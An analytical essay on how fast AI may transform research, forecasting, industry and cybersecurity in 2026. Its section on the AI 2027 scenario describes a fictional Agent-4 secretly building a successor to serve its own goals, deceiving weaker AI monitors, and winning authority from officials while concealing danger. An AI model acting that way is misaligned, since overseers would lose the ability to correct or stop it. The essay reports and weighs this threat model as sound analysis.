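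METR's staff guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. The staff think other factors probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that they cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

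The size of the speed-up surprised some forecasters. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is only part of the labor in AI research, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms are only part of AI progress, which also comes from bigger training runs and more data. Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, was more optimistic about how much researchers gain from faster coding, though others at METR disagreed. A comment on the post describes a strict bottleneck, in which researchers spend half their time on work other than coding and none of that work can go faster. Even instant coding could then at most double their output.

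The public cannot check the most important evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of what its staff found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the investigators saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis matters most for predicting whether the speed-up will continue. Mowshowitz adds that unreleased models affect the estimate, because with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

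In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

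*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) sets out two conditions for that threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed it. The company based this on expected progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The statement is therefore a forecast. The people who made it had unusually good information, but they also had an interest in the answer, because Anthropic sold shares to the public nine days later.

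Cotra also points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. In the model above, compounding requires each doubling to take less time than the last. One measured increase in speed cannot show this, because even with r below 1, progress would jump when AI first added a large amount of labor and then slow down. Repeated measurements would help distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need both figures to estimate r.

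### The CRUX papers that expert reviewers rejected

Kapoor and Narayanan have looked for the limits of AI agents as researchers through CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its most relevant experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not find the answers online. They then asked researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, to grade what the agents wrote.

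Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. NeurIPS, the conference where the authors had submitted both papers, has twice had two committees review the same submissions. The results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated the process. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. Each had $3,000 to spend on using the model, further credits for running experiments, and full internet access. They could create helper agents and send their drafts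 to AI reviewers.

Both papers failed. On the conference's six-point scale, the personas paper scored 2 and the paper on changing data scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand." Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then claimed that no useful signal existed.

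The agents had much less trouble with engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. Africa and Nguyen also liked the agents' literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

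The agents struggled once those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

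Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, rather than leaving money unspent. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one or writing it up.

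Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's designers disclose that they are known for doubting that RSI is imminent. The models are also no longer the best available, and Anthropic had limited the ability of Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model at the time, to do advanced AI research. The experiment is good evidence about what mid-2026 agents could do in six days, but weaker evidence about what a laboratory can do with an unreleased model and a much larger budget.

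This weakness may not last, because if the AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But the main experiments gave the AI reviewer only poor papers, all of which it rejected, so they don't show whether it would have recognized a good one.

### Proofs, and problems with no answer key

While agents were failing to write acceptable papers, AI was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some logic problems are. Anthropic published a separate refutation, and an internal Claude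 model had found its central algorithm without human help.

A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. A program such as Lean can check every step, so a developer can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep one that works. Developers can also use this check in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this training has driven progress in mathematics and coding, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Choosing a new research direction is an example.

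A lack of creativity does not fully explain the difference. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in the field, introduces a completely new construction. Counterexamples, which patient searching might have found, are also a minority of AI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In most of these cases, people had already stated exactly what the AI had to prove or disprove, whereas the agents in the CRUX experiment had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea.

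Other tests show the same gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, by around autumn 2028 models would complete half of all such tasks that take a person a full working year. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

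Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that companies have not targeted in training, but there is so little early data that it could easily have missed a change. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, and plan to repeat the CRUX experiments regularly with better models.

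How much this gap slows AI development depends on how much of the work a laboratory can check. Much of the work can be scored. One such score, described by Kaplan, is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. He notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. A company can have agents test thousands of changes to its training methods and keep those that lower the loss for the same computing power. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments of this kind in which agents beat human experts, including one on training small language models faster. They say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is like this and how much is open-ended.

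But a score is less useful for deciding what to measure. Pretraining loss, for example, does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve science problems. An idea may also look bad in small experiments and work only at a scale that few people would fund without other reasons to believe in it. If the next large advance requires a new paradigm, as the turn to neural networks was, agents that improve known scores could make current methods much better without finding that paradigm. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about new paradigms are therefore still reasonable, though current methods may be enough.

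### Patel, Erdil and the limits that still hold

The results in mathematics changed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Patel had argued that missing capabilities explained slow adoption, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The inference is reasonable if AI research is mostly like mathematics, where AI was also weak until recently, but less secure if research depends on judgments that nobody can score.

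The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If Patel is right, strong AGI will arrive soon enough to refute the normal technology thesis by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard. Erdil's median date falls outside their ten-year window, but the explosion to which Erdil gives a 20 percent chance would be much faster than anything they expect.

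The need for human engineers has weakened more than any other limit on AI research. Agents can now do most of the coding and experimental work, and METR's findings suggest that this has already sped up work at a leading company. The claim that a fixed supply of chips makes extra research labor useless is also no longer credible. Gradual automation was never much of a limit, because a gradual process can still have a steep rise at the end.

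Computing power still limits large experiments, and more AI labor will make it scarcer. Agents also still choose research directions badly. In the CRUX experiments they settled early on weak ideas, which suggests that automation may not end herding. Both limits lie inside the laboratories, so they could weaken even if nothing changed for hospitals, regulators or customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on at least one of these limits lasting, unless they are right that AI must also learn from the outside world before it can become strong AGI.

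## The AI 2027 scenario, in which AI removes the barriers itself

If none of those limits lasts, slow institutions are all that keeps a very capable AI system from having large effects on society. The most detailed account of how AI might get past these institutions is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It relies largely on self-deployment, in which the developer puts the AI to work, or the AI acts on its own initiative, without organizations first having to adopt it.

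The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They consider the scenario much less certain after 2026, because AI-driven research makes trends harder to extrapolate.

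### From the laboratory to the robot factory

In the scenario, AI takes over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027 and the rest of its research by August. In October a newspaper publishes a leaked memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee could stop all use of Agent-4, but China's leading AI company is only two months behind.

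The story has two endings, depending on how the committee votes. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 then gets past one barrier after another.

| Setting | Barrier | How AI gets past it | Capability this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, November 2027 | A committee that can shut the system down | Agent-5 supplies evidence that it is safe and useful | Office politics, and deceiving weaker AI monitors |
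| Government, December 2027 | Cautious officials and slow procedures | Agent-5 becomes their adviser and trades favors between them | Better advice than human staff can give, and lobbying |
| The public, mid-2028 | Safety approval and anger over lost jobs | A formal safety argument wins approval, and governments compensate workers generously | Convincing evidence and economic planning |
| The military, 2028 | Reluctance to take people out of the loop | Agent-5 warns of new Chinese weapons and promises better ones | Weapons design, and the trust of generals |
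| Industry, 2028 | Permits and other red tape | Governments create special economic zones and waive the rules there | Political influence and planning on a huge scale |
| Factories, 2028–29 | Too few robots and skilled workers | Agent-5 directs workers through phones and smart glasses, and robots build more factories | Engineering and supply-chain management |

In the political steps, Agent-5 mostly does ordinary lobbying, such as telling an official that a certain senator might support a plan in return for help with something else. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in *AI 2027* that they deliberately avoided claiming that AI could talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Much of Agent-5's influence comes from its position. It has read the company's internal messages, it runs as 400,000 copies,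 and the officials it advises already want to hear that they can safely beat China.

Slow institutions also remain in the scenario. The Pentagon's procurement process delays its use of AI in 2026. Two years later, with a superintelligence advising the government, new drugs go through the U.S. Food and Drug Administration at a speed that the scenario calls "still excruciatingly slow." Agent-5 gets around rules where a government is willing to make an exception, and otherwise waits. Like the new factories that manufacturers built around the electric motor, the special economic zones avoid the need to reform old organizations, but they would do little for an existing hospital or court.

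The zones also require governments to act very quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the buildup to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Governments moved fast then, but they were at war. In the scenario, the urgency comes from rivalry with China. Without a threat of that kind, legislatures seem unlikely to waive so many rules within a year.

Two real developments suggest that governments are willing to adopt AI early. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, Alexander noted that the Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step the scenario did not expect until late 2026. Alexander also cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But the scenario's later steps require governments to let AI make decisions, which goes much further than signing contracts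 or having employees use chatbots.

### The authors' forecasts in late 2026

By August 2026, AI progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group moved its dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent.

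All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts depend heavily on one assessment with a wide range of error. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they concern what is technically possible and leave out one of the main ways institutions might respond.

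The group has been less successful at predicting politics. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but the group acknowledged in its August update that this does not seem to have happened, and that its biggest error was about the public's level of concern about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give an older example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021 for the years up to 2026 were strikingly accurate about the technology but overall wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he has acknowledged. This record is short, but it is a reason to trust the scenario's steps after November 2027 less than the earlier ones, because the later steps depend mostly on how officials, generals and voters behave.

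### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that the scenario confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have become vastly more powerful over the past few centuries by building better tools and organizations, without any change in their brains. On this view, AI is another such tool. A more intelligent AI in a data center does not by itself have a building permit, a budget or a fleet of trucks.

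The scenario fits this distinction better than it first appears to. Until the end of 2027, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so it avoids an open coup and works to be given more authority. Its power comes from a series of permissions, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people can refuse. Keeping AI under control does not look especially hard to them, even if its goals are not fully aligned with human values. Alexander agrees that control could work while AI is close to human level, but expects it to fail against a much more capable opponent. He compares this to the difference between protecting an email account from ordinary criminals and from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency.

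The political scientist Henry Farrell gives another reason for doubt in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Farrell argues that new technologies spread slowly because they require deep social changes, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Better advice can settle a disagreement that comes from ignorance, but it does much less when a change would make one group richer and another poorer, although it could help one side win. In the scenario, governments deal with this by paying displaced workers so well that they are happy to lose their jobs, which requires money as well as intelligence.

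Narayanan and Kapoor also object that intelligence is poorly defined and can't be measured on a single scale. Alexander answers with a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the same kind of reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size has no single definition either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger. The parody answers the complaint about definitions well, but it does not address the point about power, because someone can accept that an AI system is far more intelligent than any person and still not know how long the system would take to get a factory built.

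In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the argument to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think much of the remaining error in these tasks comes from chance, so nobody can remove it, and skilled people are already close to the limit. In other tasks, such as chess, human limitations leave AI plenty of room to do better.

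Alexander sees no reason why the best people today should mark the limit. Someone judging the limits of forecasting in 1980 might have named professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found "superforecasters" who did much better, and people then built websites that combine many forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, since people improved by using better methods and tools, and will improve again by using AI. But this reply can make their prediction too easy to defend, because AI can hardly beat a human team by much if the team may use the best forecasting AI as a tool. The comparison is informative only if "simple automated tools" excludes the AI system being tested.

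### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments between AI systems, or bots, and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The table shows the scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means a team of top bots did worse than the professionals, and zero means they did equally well.

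| Season | Bots' score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead over the bots nearly disappeared within a year. The summer 2026 result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

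These tournaments avoid a problem with many earlier studies because the bots forecast events that have not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that papers claiming AI had caught up with superforecasters tested models on questions that were already settled, so information about the answers could leak to the models.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly found that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. This is a fair objection, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The objection does not apply to Metaculus, where people and bots compete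 at the same time.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026) takes that back in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville now works with a company that makes one of these agents.

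This evidence is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, since so far it has only matched them. There is also some evidence that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. On questions where they could see a prediction market's price, none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. But a market price is a demanding standard, and it will get harder to beat if AI systems start trading. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a start-up founder who claimed that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A single result like this could be luck, and less successful founders have less reason to report theirs.

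Few of the questions in these tournaments, which include Tesla's deliveries, resemble the geopolitical questions in the prediction. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts from political scientists alongside those of three AI systems, but the experts covered only six main events, far too few to rank the forecasters.

Tournaments also may not measure the kind of forecasting that Agent-5 needs. Agent-5 has to predict how one committee will react to a particular piece of evidence, after reading the members' messages. An ordinary analyst with the same access would probably do well too. So even if chance limits everyone's election forecasts, an organization could still be vulnerable to an AI system that has read its internal messages.

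### Persuasion against self-interest

One experiment came close to testing the prediction about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz with more than 1,200 participants and money at stake. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or a person who earned a bonus for success tried to talk quiz takers into a particular answer. Quiz takers followed the AI's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders'. The AI was also better at arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

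This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, especially since the model is now very old. But the human persuaders were not trained, and the quiz takers did not know the answers were wrong. They could lose a few dollars at most and had little reason to be suspicious. Persuading an official to give up authority over a powerful AI system is much harder, with rivals, lawyers and journalists arguing the other side. The guide also notes that many people expected AI to manipulate elections soon, and that this has not happened.

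The scenario may not require an AI that can persuade officials to act against what they see as their interests. Agent-5 tells officials who already want to win a race that they can win it, and conceals the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about persuasion, and the scenario's steps inside government could still happen.

### Robots, energy and chips

Physical production is also a barrier, and one that officials cannot waive. Alexander concedes that industry presents more obstacles than office work, particularly if it needs robots and rebuilt factories, but does not think they are insurmountable with AI's help. In the scenario, the special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Factories worldwide installed about half a million industrial robots a year in the early 2020s, so output would have to grow about 24-fold.

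That much growth would take four and a half years if output doubled every year. To get there in one year, output would have to double about every two and a half months, so most of the increase would have to come from converting existing factories. There would be enough metal, since 12 million robots at 100 kilograms each would weigh less than 1 percent as much as the cars the world makes in a year. Motors, gears, sensors and chips would be harder to find, and car factories don't make most of them.

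Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster if it traded with the human economy. They point out that the human economy takes about 20 years to double, while a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year and some insects double their numbers in weeks. They largely agree with Forethought's report on the "industrial explosion". In their scenario, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months.

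The car factory is a weak comparison, since it makes cars and not more car factories, and buys its machines and many of its parts from other firms. A robot economy would have to reproduce that whole network or keep buying from it. How much the doubling time matters is easy to calculate:

time to match today's world economy = doubling time × log₂(1 / starting share)

| Doubling time | Starting at 0.1% of the world economy | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
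|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 7.5 months | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 33 years | 17 years |

If the robot economy doubled every year, physical limits would delay the transformation by up to a decade, longer than in the AI 2027 scenario but much shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their timescale of decades would be about right if doubling took five years. Nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself, so there is no direct evidence for either doubling time.

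Limited energy could lengthen the doubling time. The scenario has AI using 33 gigawatts in the United States in 2026, about 2.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. If that use doubled every year, AI would need all of today's capacity in a little over five years. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect robots to make solar panels and mining equipment in advance, but that work would require the same early robots that the robot factories need.

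Chips are already a constraint in the scenario before any robots appear. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast because experiments need computing power. In a small real-world example, Carollo and colleagues reported that demand from data centers pushed up the price of memory chips in 2026. Software improved quickly during that time, but it could not quickly increase the supply of memory, because new factories usually take years to build. Better software might reduce the memory that each model needs, but cheaper models could also lead people to run more of them and leave the shortage as bad as before.

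### Whether each side assumes its conclusion

The scenario defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That includes lobbying, planning and factory design, but being better than every human at these tasks does not guarantee success at them, or that a superintelligence would overcome every barrier that human decisions create. For example, the best negotiator cannot get a deal from someone who refuses to meet, and the best engineer still has to wait for concrete to set.

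Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite problem, because their guide treats it as a basic premise that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined." Anyone who accepts this premise has rejected the scenario before examining its steps. They acknowledge this difficulty, noting that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

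In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called the opposing view "technological determinism," the belief that superintelligence will transform society on its own "by obliterating downstream bottlenecks." They object that its proponents often ignore organizations, regulation and politics. They attribute the view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down because they think little else would help.

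They do not name AI 2027, and their description of determinism fits it only in part. Alexander did write that self-improving AI would make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about its limits moot. But the scenario also describes procurement, oversight and public anger in detail. Its ending depends on a committee vote that would have stopped Agent-4 if two members had voted the other way, and a determinist would not expect so much to depend on two people.

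Several of the claims in between can be tested now, without agreement about superintelligence. If forecasting bots stay level with professionals for several more years while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that chance limits forecasting accuracy. They are wrong if the bots pull clearly ahead, especially on political questions. Researchers could repeat the quiz experiment with trained negotiators and larger sums. Construction records can show whether governments exempt AI projects from ordinary permits, and how many months this saves. Robot makers' output can show whether the time it takes production to double is falling toward a year.

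It would be most useful to measure how much authority people hand over to AI. Every step before the robot factories depends on someone letting AI act with less supervision because it has performed well and a rival is close behind. Companies and government agencies already face a smaller version of this choice when deciding whether an employee must approve an AI agent's actions. If they drop the approval step soon after agents become reliable, the scenario's account of institutions is plausible even if its dates are wrong. If they keep it for years despite the cost, institutions are a stronger barrier than Kokotajlo and colleagues assume.

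## Cyberattacks with AI agents in autumn 2026

Criminals can use AI tools without waiting for permission from the slow institutions that can delay other uses of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They write that attackers can do damage without "the slow process of organizational adoption."

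"AI as Normal Technology" therefore makes separate arguments about the economy and misuse, and the first could be right even if the second is wrong. Its case for slow economic effects rests on products, workflows and regulation. Its case on misuse rests on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

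Cyberattacks limit the claim that AI's effects don't depend on takeoff speed. "AI as Normal Technology" applied that claim in 2025 to risks as well as benefits, because both arise mainly when people deploy AI. Cyberattacks also require someone to deploy AI, but one person can do so in an afternoon. The harm therefore doesn't depend on diffusion, and the slow steps that delay economic effects do little to delay it.

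### The rise in attacks since September

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents built for authorized security testing. The attackers ran these agents on cheap open models or on commercial models, using illegally resold access. The link to AI is firm because the agency was describing attacks with identifiable AI tools. The size of the rise is much less clear, since Martin's report contains no count of incidents.

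The agency's earlier statements make the timing look odd. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, but that there was no comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). This may be partly because victims report attacks late. The statements may also concern different flaws, since AI was helping companies find many new ones, while the autumn attackers were mostly using ones that were already known.

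On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. An executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), so the title doesn't indicate how capable the attackers' AI is. The FBI based the warning on its own investigations and on reports from victims, which makes it good evidence that attackers are using AI agents, but it named no victims or culprits. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Officials attributed most of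 the widespread technology outages of recent weeks to technical faults, so these shouldn't be counted as AI attacks.

According to an earlier FBI notice, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access within three hours of first choosing a target. These are serious crimes, but attacks of this size have happened before, and nothing in the autumn's public record amounts to a catastrophe.

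### How quickly attackers and defenders adopt AI

Both FBI notices focus on Artex, an open-source tool for testing an organization's defenses. Its developer released it in July 2026, and criminals were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies kept spreading. A search of web data from June to late November found 8,427 installations visible on the internet, about 90 percent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

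Attackers have adopted AI agents faster than most businesses adopt anything, partly because they have no procurement department or regulator, but also because failed attempts do them little harm. A criminal whose tool works on 1 percent of targets can try a thousand and expect about ten successes. The gap between capability and reliability, which holds back many legitimate uses of AI, therefore does little to limit crime.

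However, chatbots had been available to the public for almost four years before the NCSC saw its marked rise. In the 2025 essay's terms, attackers still depended on invention and innovation, because somebody had to build a working tool and models had to become good and cheap enough to run it. After that, attackers skipped most of the delay in adoption. According to ThreatRoundup, humans still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so the supply of willing criminals remains a limit, though a looser one if each criminal can attack many targets at once.

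Defenders face nearly all the obstacles that attackers avoid. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded, and such clear feedback suits automated tools. AI has the same advantage in mathematics and coding. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success.

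Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers, because defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A faulty update can shut down a company's network as thoroughly as an attack would, and Chismon says some board members would see little difference between the two. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. The British government plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in public networks, but Chismon says that nobody should rely on such systems yet.

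Hospitals, schools and utilities have particular trouble keeping up. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. Buying better defenses also takes time. *Adoption of Advanced Cybersecurity Tools by Organizations*, a study based on interviews with 19 executives and security experts, found that technical integration, organizational readiness and dealings with vendors all hindered adoption. A hospital that wants an AI tool for spotting sepsis runs into much the same problems, so the obstacles that slow AI's benefits also slow the defense against its misuse.

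Better AI can even add to the defenders' workload, because finding flaws faster means more fixes to install. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. But a fix protects only the organizations that install it. If a hospital's staff can test and install 50 fixes a month, and the number they need rises from 40 to 200, their backlog grows by 150 every month.

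### Why a faster takeoff would widen the gap

A simple model shows how the pace of AI progress affects this imbalance. Suppose that the capability of attackers' tools doubles every T months, measured for instance by the length of task they can complete. Suppose also that defenders adjust to each new level L months after attackers start using it. Attackers' tools are then ahead of the ones defenders have prepared for by a factor of

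gap = 2^(L / T)

These invented figures show how the gap grows:

| Capability doubles every | Defenders 12 months behind | Defenders 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2 times |

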